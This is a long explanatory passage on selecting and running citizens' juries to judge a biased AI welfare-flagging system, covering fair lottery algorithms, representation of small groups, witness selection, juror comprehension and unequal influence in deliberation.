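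The gap can be wider when the quotas concern opinions. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, imagine a climate panel of 100 in a place where 18% of people, but only 5% of volunteers, are not very concerned about the climate. A simple draw from 1,000 volunteers would seat about five such people, but the quota requires at least 16. To fill 16 seats from these 50 volunteers, the organiser has to give them a 32% chance of being selected, on average. The other 950 share 84 seats, so their average chance is below 9%.

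Several political theorists regard equal chances of selection as a central advantage of sortition because they give every citizen the same claim to a share of power. A lottery that nobody can manipulate also makes an assembly's recommendations harder to discredit. Between 2017 and 2018, an employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal connections, and opponents of its recommendations used this to question whether the assembly was biased. An agency that already faces complaints about its software would find such a lapse even harder to explain.

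### Making chances as equal as the quotas allow

Older selection programs use greedy algorithms, which pick people one at a time and at each step avoid anyone who seems likely to cause a quota violation later. They usually find a valid panel, but they don't control each volunteer's chance of being selected. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that draws a whole panel at once. It finds panels that satisfy the quotas, then sets the probability of drawing each one so that volunteers' chances are as equal as possible. The paper's preferred measure of equality is leximin, which means raising the lowest chance as far as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on.

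Suppose five people volunteer for a panel of three. The quotas require two women and one man, and also one benefit claimant and two people who don't claim benefits. Ana is a woman who claims benefits, and Bea and Cleo are women who don't. Emil is a man who claims benefits, and Finn is a man who doesn't. There are ten possible groups of three, but only these satisfy the quotas:

- Ana, Bea and Finn
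- Ana, Cleo and Finn
- Bea, Cleo and Emil

Without quotas, everyone would have a 60% chance of a seat. With quotas, Emil never sits with Ana or Finn, so raising his chance lowers theirs. The lowest chance is as high as possible when the panel with Emil has a probability of 50%, which gives Emil, Ana and Finn 50% each. The other 50% can be split in any way between the two remaining panels. If all of it went to the one with Bea, she would be certain of a seat and Cleo would have only a 50% chance. Leximin splits it evenly, so both have a 75% chance.

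| Chance of a seat | Ana | Bea | Cleo | Emil | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking people one at a time | 60% | 70% | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| Leximin | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Each valid panel equally likely | 67% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% |

The figures in the top row are for a simple greedy program that picks at random among the people who can still complete a valid panel. Emil has only a 40% chance of being selected because he fits into just one of the three possible panels. If the organiser instead draws one of those panels with equal probability, his chance falls to one in three.

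There are too many possible panels to list. With 1,000 volunteers and 100 seats, the number has 140 digits, and even finding one panel that meets the quotas can be computationally hard. The leximin program therefore starts with a few valid panels and calculates the fairest lottery over them. It then searches for the panel that would most improve the lottery, adds it, and recalculates. When no further panel would help, the lottery is provably as fair as the quotas permit.

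Flanigan and colleagues used data from ten real panels in Europe and North America to compare leximin with the greedy program that the Sortition Foundation, a British panel recruiter, had used before. In nine of the panels, the greedy program left some volunteers with almost no chance of a seat. One panel had 250 volunteers for 20 seats, an average chance of 8%. The unluckiest volunteer had a chance of at most 0.17% under the greedy program and 4% under leximin. Across the ten panels, the lowest chance under leximin was between 26% and 65% of the average chance, with a median of 49%. In the median pool, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under the greedy program than anybody had under leximin.

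The greedy program neglected volunteers with many characteristics overrepresented in the pool, such as older graduates in a pool full of older people and graduates. A welfare office would not worry about missing most of them. Flanigan and colleagues had no reason to believe that the program excluded groups such as young women, and in the one panel they checked, the two programs represented such groups about equally well. Leximin is fairer to volunteers, but it does little to bring in people who seldom volunteer.

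An agency that people distrust may do better with a lottery they can watch. In the method that Flanigan and colleagues studied, the organiser publishes an anonymised list of 1,000 valid panels, numbered 000 to 999, and uses lottery machines to draw the three digits of the winning panel. A volunteer who appears on 47 of the panels can see that their chance of selection is 4.7%. Organisers tried this for an assembly in Michigan in 2020. In tests on 11 real pools, converting the fairest lottery into such a list barely reduced its fairness.

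### Correcting for who volunteers

Leximin equalises chances among the volunteers and takes no account of people who never replied. The method that Flanigan and colleagues proposed in 2020 aims at equal chances for the whole population. Let q be the probability that a person volunteers if invited. The organiser then draws from the pool with probabilities proportional to 1/q:

chance of moving from pool to panel = number of seats × (1/q) / (sum of 1/q over everyone in the pool)

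A person's overall chance of a seat depends on q, their chance of volunteering, multiplied by their selection weight, 1/q, so differences in willingness cancel out. Suppose 1,000 claimants and 1,000 other residents are invited to join a jury of 12, and 10 claimants (1%) and 50 others (5%) volunteer. Each claimant who volunteers has a weight of 100 and each of the others a weight of 20, for a total of 2,000. A claimant in the pool therefore has a 60% chance of a seat, and any other volunteer has a 12% chance. On average, each group gets six seats, and everyone invited had the same 0.6% chance at the start.

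Organisers don't know q, the chance that a person will volunteer if invited, because they have details of the people who volunteered but not of those who ignored the letter. Flanigan and colleagues estimated it by comparing the pool for the climate assembly with 1,915 respondents to a general population survey. The least willing people in the pool had an estimated q of 0.78%, about a quarter of the average. In a simulated population of 60 million with these rates, their method gave everybody close to the same chance of a seat. Under the greedy program, people's chances ranged from less than half of an equal chance to 1.3 times as much. Because the simulation took the estimated rates as true, it shows that the correction works if the rates are right but doesn't test the rates themselves.

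The correction also assumes that everybody has some chance of volunteering. If claimants who are afraid of the welfare office never reply, no weight can bring them in, and the extra seats go to claimants who are not afraid. Spada and Peixoto object more generally that quotas and weights can correct for recorded characteristics, such as education, but not for unrecorded ones, such as a dislike of meetings. Recruiting a larger panel doesn't remove the bias. Compulsory service might not remove it either, since American trial juries are compulsory and still often overrepresent white, older and more educated people.

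### Dropouts and other aims for the lottery

Months often pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members drop out. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, looked at dropouts from 25 assemblies, three in the United States and 22 in Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates. Likely reasons are that childcare falls through or an employer changes a shift, which people with less money find harder to work around. If a jury has two claimants and each has a one in four chance of dropping out, there is a 44% chance that at least one will be missing on the first morning.

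Organisers have to choose alternates before they know who will drop out. Some select a second panel with the same quotas. Assos and colleagues instead estimate each member's probability of dropping out from past assemblies and simulate 300 possible sets of dropouts. Their program then picks the alternates who would, on average, bring the panel closest to its quotas. In tests that assumed the estimated probabilities were correct, a reserve half the size of the panel did as well as having the entire pool on call.

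The results were less clear for actual dropouts from three American assemblies. The new methods generally did better than the older rules of thumb, but in two of the three assemblies the best version assumed that everyone was equally likely to drop out. This suggests that the estimates of each person's chance of dropping out were poor. The researchers had little usable data because most organisers had not recorded the same characteristics. A welfare office could also spend money on childcare and transport so that fewer people drop out.

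Lotteries that give every volunteer the same chance of selection can still differ in which people they seat together. Two claimants with a 50% chance each might always sit together or never do so. In *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), de Azevedo and Gölz point out that the usual leximin program settles this by accident, because it stops as soon as it has a small set of panels that yields the right chances. They propose making the draw as random as possible within the quotas. In its simplest form, this means drawing people at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a panel passes, so that every valid panel is equally likely. Their program gets the same result much faster.

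Researchers had data from 86 real lotteries. On the 39 where every program finished, they compared the usual leximin program with a version that aimed for the same individual chances but was otherwise as random as possible. The more random version produced panels with about 10% more distinct combinations of characteristics. They also removed one set of quotas at a time, such as those for age, and measured how often the panels would have met them anyway. The usual leximin program had no chance of meeting many of the removed quotas. This matters to a welfare office, because the missing quota might be the one for claimants.

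The simple version lowers the chance of selection for people who fit into few panels, as it did for Emil. Across 47 lotteries, the lowest individual chance averaged 3.4% with the simple version and 8% with leximin. The version designed to produce leximin chances avoids most of this loss, but it finished within the time limit for only 48 of the 86.

### How often a small group gets no seat

Under any of these methods, a small panel can still include nobody from a small group. If a group makes up a share p of the population and the organiser draws n people at random, the chance that nobody from the group is selected is (1 − p)^n. For a group that is 3% of the population and a panel of 30, that chance is 0.97^30, or 40%.

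| Group's share of the population | Panel of 24 | Panel of 30 | Panel of 40 | Panel of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 74% | 67% | 33% |
| 3% | 48% | 40% | 30% | 4% |
| 5% | 29% | 21% | 13% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 8% | 4% | 1% | under 0.1% |

The table gives the chance that a group gets no seat on the panel. The median panel in the OECD database has 40 members, so an organiser who relies on chance will quite often miss a group that makes up 3% of the population. The organiser would need a panel of 99 to have a 95% chance of seating at least one member of that group, and a panel of 299 for a group that makes up 1%.

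A single juror from a group may not be enough, because they have nobody to back them up and may seem to speak for the whole group. On a panel of 30, the chance that a group making up 3% of the population gets two or more seats is only 23%. These figures assume that the group's members are as willing to volunteer as everyone else. If they are half as willing and the organiser sets no quota for them, the chance that they get no seat rises from 40% to 63%.

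Proportional quotas may not guarantee a small group a seat. A group that makes up 3% of the population is entitled to 0.9 of a seat on a panel of 30. Organisers commonly round such figures down to set the minimum and up to set the maximum, so the panel could include one member of the group or none, but not two. To guarantee the group two seats, the organiser would have to give it more than its proportional share.

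Small panels also don't reliably show what the majority thinks. Spada and Peixoto calculate that if 60% of a population favours a policy, the share in a random sample of 40 people will usually fall between 45% and 75% before deliberation. For a jury of 18, like those in Manchester and Coventry, the margin would be about 23 percentage points either way.

### Quotas for women and for migrants, but no migrant women

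Quotas usually apply to one characteristic at a time. A jury of 20 can exactly meet quotas of ten women and two migrants even if both migrants are men. If migrant men and women volunteer equally often, the chance that both are men is about one in four. If eight of ten migrant volunteers are men and the organiser draws two of the ten at random, the chance is 62%.

The gap matters for an AI system because its errors can also cluster among people who belong to a particular combination of groups. The welfare software might wrongly flag migrant mothers far more often than either women or migrants in general, perhaps because it misreads a pattern of part-time work and payments from abroad. Two migrant men on the jury would have no particular reason to know about these errors.

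An organiser can set a quota for a combination of characteristics, as Flanigan and colleagues suggest for urban and rural supporters of each American party, but a panel has too few seats to do this for many combinations. Spada and Peixoto consider a panel that should include every combination of age, income, education, location and gender. With five equally sized categories for each of the first four and two for gender, it would need 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 members, one for each combination. Replacing one of the five-category characteristics with one that includes a 10% minority would double the number to 2,500. A jury of 20 can protect perhaps two or three combinations, so someone has to decide before the draw which ones matter. The office's error rates for each combination would be a better basis for that decision than the census.

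### What standard quotas miss

For the welfare system, the most relevant characteristic may not appear in the census. Suppose that the office's 2,000 claimants live in a city of 100,000 adults. Under the current setting, the software wrongly flags 300 of them, or 0.3% of the adults in the city. If the organiser draws a jury of 24 from all adults, there is a 93% chance that it will include none of these 300 people, and a 62% chance that it will include no claimants. The jury could still match the city in age, sex, education and district.

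Organisers may add quotas that fit the topic, as they did with climate concern. A quota for people who have been investigated is harder to set up because the organiser has to identify them. The office has their names, but claimants may not want it to share them. If the organiser asks the volunteers instead, some will prefer not to answer, and others may not know that software was involved in their case. Some might also lie to get a seat. De Azevedo and Gölz cite earlier work showing that in a large pool, dishonest volunteers can raise their own chances under leximin almost to certainty by claiming the right characteristics. They prove, under certain assumptions, that making all valid panels equally likely limits this kind of manipulation as much as any method can.

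Some people never receive an invitation. According to Spada and Peixoto, even official lists such as electoral registers may omit immigrants, homeless people and residents of informal settlements. Organisers who write to households will also miss people without a fixed address, who may well depend on benefits. They can instead choose areas at random and send recruiters door to door, but this still misses homeless people. Eligibility rules exclude others. Some assemblies admit only people with the right to vote, so a migrant without that right could not serve, even if the AI system assesses them every month.

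Others receive the letter but cannot use it or do not trust it. A letter in one language loses people who can't read it, and those who can may still be unable to follow several days of testimony without an interpreter. A claimant may also hesitate to send personal details to an office that can stop their payments, and a migrant with an insecure permit may avoid any official list. Research that Spada and Peixoto cite found six main reasons why people decline to join mini-publics:

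- they concentrate on their private lives
- they doubt their own political competence
- they avoid public meetings
- they have other commitments on the dates
- they feel alienated from politics
- they expect the panel to have no effect

Anyone convening a jury on a welfare system would also have to address fear of the organiser, which is not on this list. An independent organiser could send the letters under its own name and promise not to tell the welfare office who replied. The office could address the last reason on the list by stating in the invitation what it will do with the verdict.

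### The EU-CIEMBLY proposals

EU-CIEMBLY, an EU-funded research project that began in January 2024, is trying to redesign citizens' assemblies around intersectionality. Intersectionality means that disadvantages such as poverty, disability and migration status combine, so people in several marginalised groups face barriers that others in each group do not. *Theoretical models for an intersectional and inclusive citizens' assembly* (Roy and Greaves, 2024) sets out six models for the project. One would include people from several marginalised groups among both the members and the staff who run the assembly. Another would recruit for a range of perspectives instead of relying only on identities. A third would give marginalised people a separate space to work out their views, and a fourth would let communities help govern and design the assembly. The last two concern how members handle conflict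 and build relationships.

The project has since moved on to pilots, all on housing. In *EU-CIEMBLY Project*, Lopes describes the first, held in Colchester, England, in February and March 2026, as a test of designing an assembly with the community. The second, held in Cyprus in April and May, tested recruitment and content that took intersectionality into account. The project planned the third for November 2026 as a Europe-wide online assembly for people deeply affected by housing insecurity.

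*Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies*, a September 2026 article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, reports on the project's policy brief. One of the brief's eight recommendations is that organisers treat intersectionality as a continuous practice rather than a box to tick during recruitment. In practice, this means providing childcare, transport and digital training, and checking throughout whether people can still take part. The brief also recommends steady funding for civil society organisations that work with people in several marginalised groups.

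The practical support addresses known reasons for refusing and dropping out, and the Colchester approach could let claimants influence the question before jury selection. But neither Lopes nor CORDIS gives figures on who attended the pilots, so it is hard to judge whether the new recruitment methods reached more people than ordinary quotas would have. Roy and Greaves also acknowledge that changing the usual sampling method raises questions about an assembly's legitimacy.

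Spada and Peixoto would accept that drawback. They think organisers should stop justifying small panels by claiming that they represent the population. They suggest, among other alternatives, using panels to include a specific group that has been left out. For example, the welfare office could draw jurors by lottery from its 2,000 claimants instead of from all 100,000 adults in the city. Because 15% of claimants are wrongly flagged, the chance that a jury of 24 would include no wrongly flagged claimants would fall from 93% to 2%. But residents who don't claim benefits would have no chance of a seat, even though they help pay for every faulty claim that the office misses.

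## Expert witnesses and briefing materials

Even a jury drawn entirely from benefit claimants would start out knowing little about the software. A claimant who has been investigated can describe the experience, but cannot tell from one case how often the system makes mistakes or whom they mostly affect. Jurors rely on witnesses and written briefings for that information, so the people who choose the witnesses and write the briefings can have a good deal of influence over the verdict.

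### What witnesses do

Three citizens' juries on onshore wind farms met in the Scottish towns of Coldstream, Helensburgh and Aberfeldy in the autumn and winter of 2013–14. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues interviewed the seven witnesses who took part and compared the juries with nine other projects on energy and the environment (*Experts and evidence in deliberation*, 2020).

Each jury heard five witnesses on the first of its two Saturdays. One gave neutral background, two argued for wind farms and two argued against them. They gave talks of 10 to 15 minutes, and each session ended with about 20 minutes of questions. Jurors took home a handbook, and the witnesses answered leftover questions by email before the second Saturday, when the jurors deliberated. The other projects each had at least five witnesses, and five was the most common number.

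The neutral witness caused the most trouble. Jurors found the introduction helpful, but they and some of the other witnesses doubted that it was neutral, and one witness complained that nobody was there to cross-examine the speaker. Jurors at least know to expect a slant from a partisan witness, and they hear the other side straight afterwards. But all seven witnesses also disliked the two-sided format, most of them because the issue had more than two sides. The welfare system example has at least four, so jurors would need to hear from supporters of each of the two thresholds, somebody who wants more caseworkers, and somebody who would drop the software.

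Recruiting witnesses is hard. The Scottish organisers approached 25 people to get seven witnesses, all men, one of whom sat on the board that chose them. Most of those who declined said they had no time, often because of family or caring responsibilities. None of the projects that Roberts and colleagues examined paid witnesses for their time. A welfare office's lawyer would attend as part of the job, but a claimant might lose a day's wages.

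### Safeguards

An oversight panel called the Stewarding Board chose the witnesses for the wind farm juries and supervised the handbook. Its members came from organisations with a range of opinions about wind farms, according to *Citizens' juries on wind farm development in Scotland*, from ClimateXChange, the research centre behind the project. Opponents have a motive to look for slant in each other's evidence, and they know the subject well enough to find it. The British AI juries instead had a panel of three outsiders check their materials.

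Jurors can also choose witnesses themselves. Roberts and colleagues rank the options by how much say jurors have, from a list the commissioning body recommends (worst) to witnesses the jurors name (best). Two juries on nuclear power in South Australia in 2016 came close to the best option. The first, with 50 members, chose from 85 people who had made submissions to a public inquiry. The second had 350 members and a list of 200 candidates, 40 of whom the jurors had added.

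However, new jurors may not know what they need to find out, and may pick witnesses who already agree with them. Two other Australian projects dealt with this by having organisers or an oversight panel choose the first day's witnesses and jurors choose later ones. A welfare jury that met over two weekends could do the same.

Publishing the evidence in advance gives outsiders a chance to correct it before the vote. The Scottish organisers asked to see witnesses' slides beforehand, but nobody sent any, and some witnesses later made unsupported claims. An organiser could make early submission a condition of appearing. Two of the other projects streamed their hearings live, which at least let experts who were not there catch mistakes.

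A jury on software also has to separate the organisers from the analysts. On the second day in Scotland, two organisers acted as information officers, looking up facts in the handbook and correcting misunderstandings. That role is modest when the facts are already in print, but on the welfare jury somebody would have to produce new figures overnight, such as the rate of wrongful flags among migrant mothers, and decide which years to include and what counts as a wrongful flag. Developers who did this would be assessing their own work, and an organiser who did it would lose its neutrality as soon as anyone disputed the figures. It would be safer to give an outside analyst access to the data and let both the developers and a claimants' organisation check the calculations.

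### Evidence for a jury on bias

Unlike jurors considering a wind farm, jurors considering bias in an AI system need confidential records from the organization that runs it, to learn the error rates for each group. The organization may not have those rates. A welfare office that uses AI to flag claims, for example, can count wrongful flags because investigators look into every flagged claim, but it doesn't know how many faulty claims it missed, because nobody checked the rest. Without that number, an analyst cannot calculate the base rates or false positive rates central to the dispute.

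The office could find out by investigating a random sample of claims that the software passed. In group B, the software passes 750 claims, of which 50 are faulty. A sample of 100 would contain about seven faulty claims on average, but by chance it could easily contain as few as two or as many as 11. The office's estimate of missed claims in B could therefore be between about 15 and 80. Jurors should see that range as well as the best estimate. They should also know that the check would put more than 90 honest people through an investigation to improve the estimate.

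The jury needs the same figures for the human process that the software replaces. People will compare the two even without data. In an Austrian study of software that scores job-seekers, one participant preferred a system with mistakes to a counsellor who disliked them, and another argued that human decisions are always subjective. The welfare office could measure its caseworkers' error rates for groups A and B with a blind test on old claims, and print them in the same table as the software's. The caseworkers might treat the two groups more unequally than the software does, or less.

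Someone who has been wrongly investigated can tell jurors things that are not in the figures, such as how long the payments stopped, what the letters said and whether the office ever apologised. Roberts and colleagues found that mini-publics rarely hear from witnesses with this kind of personal experience, although at least half of the wind farm witnesses thought it would have improved the hearings. Others objected that such people lack scientific judgement. That would be a good reason not to ask claimants about base rates, but they could still testify about what only they know. The office could write to people whom investigators had cleared and invite them to contact the organiser, who could offer to pay them and let them testify anonymously.

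This testimony is itself biased, because some of the people with most at stake cannot give it. Under Option 2, the office would wrongly flag 60 more honest people in group B than it does now, and those people can't yet know who they are. Nobody can testify to being personally harmed by a missed faulty claim either, since all taxpayers share the cost. A jury that heard only from wrongly flagged people in group A might choose Option 2 without considering the people in group B who would be wrongly flagged instead. The organiser could invite people in group B who have already been wrongly investigated to describe what those 60 would face.

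### The Brussels jury on electricity

A jury in Brussels gives an example of these choices for one particular AI system. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes how residents considered hypothetical software that would decide which households get electricity during a brownout, when there is not enough power for everyone. The jury was part of a research project on sharing energy.

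An outside organisation recruited 100 volunteers through online and street campaigns and drew 20 of them by stratified lottery. It also ran the sessions and recruited the witnesses, although the researchers had a say in the choice. The jury met for three eight-hour weekend sessions and spent about a third of the time learning. A computer scientist and a legal scholar gave evidence, and jurors took home a folder of background material in plain language. They then ranked household types and values, and wrote short utopian or dystopian stories about life with the system, which they could have an AI image generator illustrate.

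The jury's main output was a list of seven principles for the system:

- guarantee everyone's primary needs
- redistribute in favour of disadvantaged people
- check a household's situation before cutting it off
- exclude certain discriminatory data
- collect as little data as the system needs to work properly
- make the algorithms open to audit, in ordinary language
- let users object, and take their objections into account

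An engineer could not build the system from this list. The system would need medical information to avoid cutting off somebody on a home ventilator, but it should also collect as little data as possible. In a bad shortage, there might not be enough power even for primary needs. Pop Stefanija and Heyman concede that the list resembles the abstract principles that experts usually write. This is partly because the system had no dataset, model or deployment plan, so the researchers had no definite answers when jurors repeatedly asked what data it would use and how it would decide.

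Jurors came closer to a real trade-off when they had to choose which of two fictional households should get power. They argued about solidarity, vulnerability and equity, and seemed to conclude that some of these dilemmas might be too complex for an AI system to resolve. They could not take this further because the researchers had told the facilitators to discourage questions about whether AI should be used at all, on the grounds that the project was about AI. One juror wrote afterwards that the process was biased on many levels, above all because there was no debate about whether AI was necessary or desirable.

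The researchers acknowledge this but still see value in the method. People without technical training learned enough to discuss a complicated system and could draw on their own circumstances. They also gave their views before anyone had built anything, whereas the public usually gets involved after something has gone wrong. However, both witnesses were academics, which left no room for people with practical knowledge, such as members of local energy-sharing schemes. Pop Stefanija and Heyman attribute this to logistics and to their own assumptions about who counts as an expert.

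Although jurors were paid, only 14 of the 20 came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the last. A welfare jury that lost more than half its members would probably lose the balance its quotas had secured.

The researchers imposed the most serious restriction before the jury met, so hiring an independent organiser did not prevent it. A welfare office could impose a similar restriction in one line of its contract with the organiser, and should therefore publish the contract along with the briefing.

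### What jurors can understand

Whether lay people can follow this kind of evidence is partly an empirical question. In an early study, *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) used an online survey to test comprehension of three fairness definitions, including statistical parity. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested whether people could use metrics to find a bias. They gave 35 human resources staff and 35 job-seekers a dashboard that used artificial data and four metrics to show how software that suggests vacancies treated different groups.

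Participants chose a characteristic, such as age or gender, and had to name the group that fared worst. Forty-two of the 70 got it right, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" when they should have named women. But even after using the dashboard, participants had a median score of only 43% on a test of understanding. Those who found the bias had spent more time on the task but did not understand the metrics better than the others. The dashboard made the worst-off group easy to see.

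People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their confidence correlated more strongly with how familiar they felt with fairness metrics (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26). The human resources staff did no better than the job-seekers, which weakens the case for leaving the choice of metric to professionals in the field.

Jurors would probably do better than these results suggest. The participants worked alone online for little more than an hour, with nobody to ask. Nearly three-quarters of the marks involved the dashboard's overall fairness score, which combines the four metrics using weights, and a jury could do without that score. Even so, a juror who can identify the worst-off group may not be able to work out how moving the threshold affects the other group.

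Verheyden and colleagues suggest testing people's understanding before a group discussion and giving more weight to the opinions of those who do well. The organiser could easily adopt the first suggestion by asking jurors whether raising the threshold for group A would increase or reduce the number of faulty claims missed in that group, and explaining the point again if many get it wrong. Weighting votes by test scores would be much harder to defend, because the lowest scores might come from the people the system affects most.

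The Austrian study provides some evidence for that worry. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 43 people without AI expertise to consider software that the country's public employment agency had planned to use to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The agency shelved it in 2021 after privacy objections. Twelve people took part alone and 31 in eight groups. Four groups were domain experts such as job counsellors, two were job-seekers and two were members of the public.

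Participants could consult 36 printed sheets, each with a question about the system and a short answer. They then had to work out whether a fictional job-seeker called Harald could change his data, which category the system would put him in, what support he would get and whether he could appeal. The averages below come from the individual results that Schmude and colleagues published.

| Participants | Number | Average correct answers out of 4 |
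|---|---|---|
| Alone | 12 | 3.2 |
| In groups: domain experts | 16 | 2.6 |
| In groups: general public | 7 | 1.9 |
| In groups: job-seekers | 8 | 1.5 |

The experts' lead comes from one group of five, mostly job trainers, who all answered everything correctly. The other expert groups averaged 2.0, about the same as the public. People may have done better alone because they could concentrate, but those who worked alone also had more time for the tasks, and 11 of the 12 had been to university, compared with about half of those in groups.

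The job-seekers' results matter most for a jury on bias, because they were the people the system would have scored. Some of them gave up. One said they were too stupid for the task, and another compared the sheets to court letters, where they understood every word but not the context. Schmude and colleagues blame both the explanations and the atmosphere in these groups, and recommend designing such material with the people it concerns. A welfare office could test its briefing on claimants first and rewrite whatever they cannot follow. Jurors could then read the figures individually before discussing them, since group work helped people interpret the system and share experience but did not help them do the calculations.

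Explanations also changed what people thought of the system. One participant had favoured it because it could help busy staff, but turned against it after seeing that it rated men above women and counted caring duties only for women. Two others in the same group also changed their votes. Seven of the eight groups rejected the system.

### Whether choosing the witnesses decides the verdict

If information can change votes like this, whoever chooses the witnesses may also determine the verdict. The wind farm juries offer some support for this objection. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, surveyed the jurors at the start, after the witnesses had spoken, after a period of reflection and after deliberation. In all three juries, the information phase influenced opinions most. In an earlier jury of 12 in Far North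 Queensland, Australia, opinions also changed far more before formal discussion began than afterwards.

Jurors hear witnesses in order to learn, so a change of mind after hearing evidence is not in itself a sign of manipulation. The information phase also includes jurors' own questions and informal conversations. But the surveys suggest that an agency trying to steer a jury would have more influence through the evidence than through the discussion.

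Organisers might do best to concentrate on the prepared material. *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered*, by the British innovation foundation Nesta, reports an experiment with 280 people in 36 workshops on AI in public services. All watched nine short videos that independent reviewers had checked for balance, and a random half of the workshops also included questions to an AI expert. Participants' ratings of things such as their trust in and knowledge of public-sector AI rose by about 0.39 points on a five-point scale, with or without the expert.

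Nesta suggests that the videos had already answered most of the participants' questions. If so, whoever made the videos would have had much of the influence, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of the videos from that of the discussion. It also involved only one expert and did not measure how much participants learned. Live questioning may matter more on a welfare jury, where the experts would disagree.

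The usual reply to the objection is that opposing witnesses and a mixed oversight panel keep the evidence balanced, and they do seem to help. The Scottish jurors noticed a slant in the neutral witness, questioned the others closely and tried to find out why they disagreed. The same evidence can also lead people to different conclusions. The three wind farm juries heard largely the same witnesses, but their opinions moved by different amounts and in different directions. In the Austrian study, 13 of the 43 participants changed their votes, seven towards rejecting the system and six towards accepting it, though three of those six were in a single group that seemed to value agreement over argument.

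Opposing witnesses are less useful for catching points that all of them omit. Two experts who disagree about the threshold will correct each other's figures, but if both want to keep the software, neither will argue for dropping it. The welfare office's oversight panel should therefore include someone who opposes the system altogether, and jurors should be able to call a witness on a question nobody had planned to discuss.

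None of these studies gave similar juries deliberately different sets of witnesses, which would be the most direct test of the objection. The welfare office could run this test by convening two juries, one with witnesses it chose and one with witnesses chosen by claimants' organisations. With 20 people on each, a difference between the verdicts might be due to chance. But if large majorities on both juries chose the same threshold, it would be hard to argue that the witness list had determined the result.

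## Discussion, unequal influence and the vote

After hearing the witnesses, the jurors have to settle on an answer. Discussion lets them test what they have heard against each other's experience. It also lets confident speakers take over, and the people whom a biased system harms may be the least used to speaking in meetings.

### How a facilitated discussion runs

*Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) describes two juries in Greater Manchester that spent more than half of their three days in discussion. The 17 members of each jury considered whether a health service body should link patients' records for research and who should have access to them. After each witness, small groups noted the main points and reported them to the whole jury, and jurors corrected each other's misunderstandings. The groups'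 membership changed so that everyone worked with everyone else. On a welfare jury, this would give a claimant whose first group ignored them other jurors to speak to.

Ground rules include letting people finish speaking. The facilitator enforces the rules, invites quiet jurors to speak and does not share personal opinions. In the Manchester juries, groups listed reasons for and against each option, and each juror then divided three votes among the reasons they found most important. The lead facilitator wrote the report on a screen and edited it until the jurors accepted it as a fair account of their views.

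Whoever types the report has some power over it. "Honest people in both groups should run the same risk" and "should run a similar risk" would justify different thresholds, so jurors on the welfare system should vote on the exact words.

### What discussion should add to a survey

A survey records the opinions people already have. In a discussion, a juror who likes the office's current threshold has to explain to someone from group A why a one-in-three risk of investigation is acceptable, and may find the explanation unconvincing.

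Changed minds are only weak evidence that this has happened, because people also change their minds to fit in. Totals can also hide changes. In one Manchester jury, six members thought at the start that local authorities planning care homes should have access to the records, and six thought so at the end, although three jurors had switched in each direction.

Recordings are more informative, because researchers can check whether jurors give relevant reasons and respond to each other's. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* report used recordings this way and found that the quality of deliberation varied between weekends.

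It is harder to show that the discussion, rather than the briefing, changed jurors' views. *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) quotes Eoin O'Malley, who took part in the Irish constitutional conventions, on research in which people who discussed the evidence changed their views more than people who only received it. But in the Scottish wind farm juries, opinions changed most while jurors were hearing witnesses. A welfare office could find out what discussion added to its own jury by sending the same briefing and videos to 100 people at home and comparing their answers with the jurors'.

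### Sanders and Young on calm argument

The political scientist Lynn Sanders and the philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that the usual norms of deliberation favour people who are already used to being heard. In Scudder's (2015) summary of their argument, a rule that permits only rational argument helps those in power, including white men, and excludes people who communicate in other ways, such as through emotion or rhetoric. A claimant who gets angry while describing how the office stopped their payments may seem less credible than an official who calmly explains the error rates, even though the claimant knows something the official doesn't.

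Sanders wanted more room for testimony, in which people describe their own situation without having to propose something for everyone. Young wanted deliberation to include storytelling and rhetoric as well as argument.

Defenders of deliberation can reply that a good argument is the best means people without status or numbers have of defeating a powerful opponent. That works only if jurors recognise a good argument whoever makes it. Lupia and Norton similarly think that deliberation can make a decision legitimate only if participants truly enter as equals. Whether they do depends partly on who speaks and whose views the others take up, and researchers have measured both.

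### Who speaks and who has influence

In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) randomly assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, with anywhere from zero to five women in each. Each group had to agree on a principle for redistributing money that its members would earn in a later task. The researchers rolled dice to decide whether a group would vote by majority or had to be unanimous. With equal participation, each person would have taken 20% of the speaking time.

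| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

A lone woman spoke much less than the men under majority rule, but only slightly less under unanimity. Karpowitz and colleagues think this is because a group that needs every vote has to include everybody, whereas a majority can ignore the rest. Unanimity also helped lone men, who took 29% of the speaking time in groups with four women. Women did best under majority rule when there were four of them. Having three didn't help, though the researchers had expected it to. There were only six to ten groups of each mixed type, so chance may explain some of the differences.

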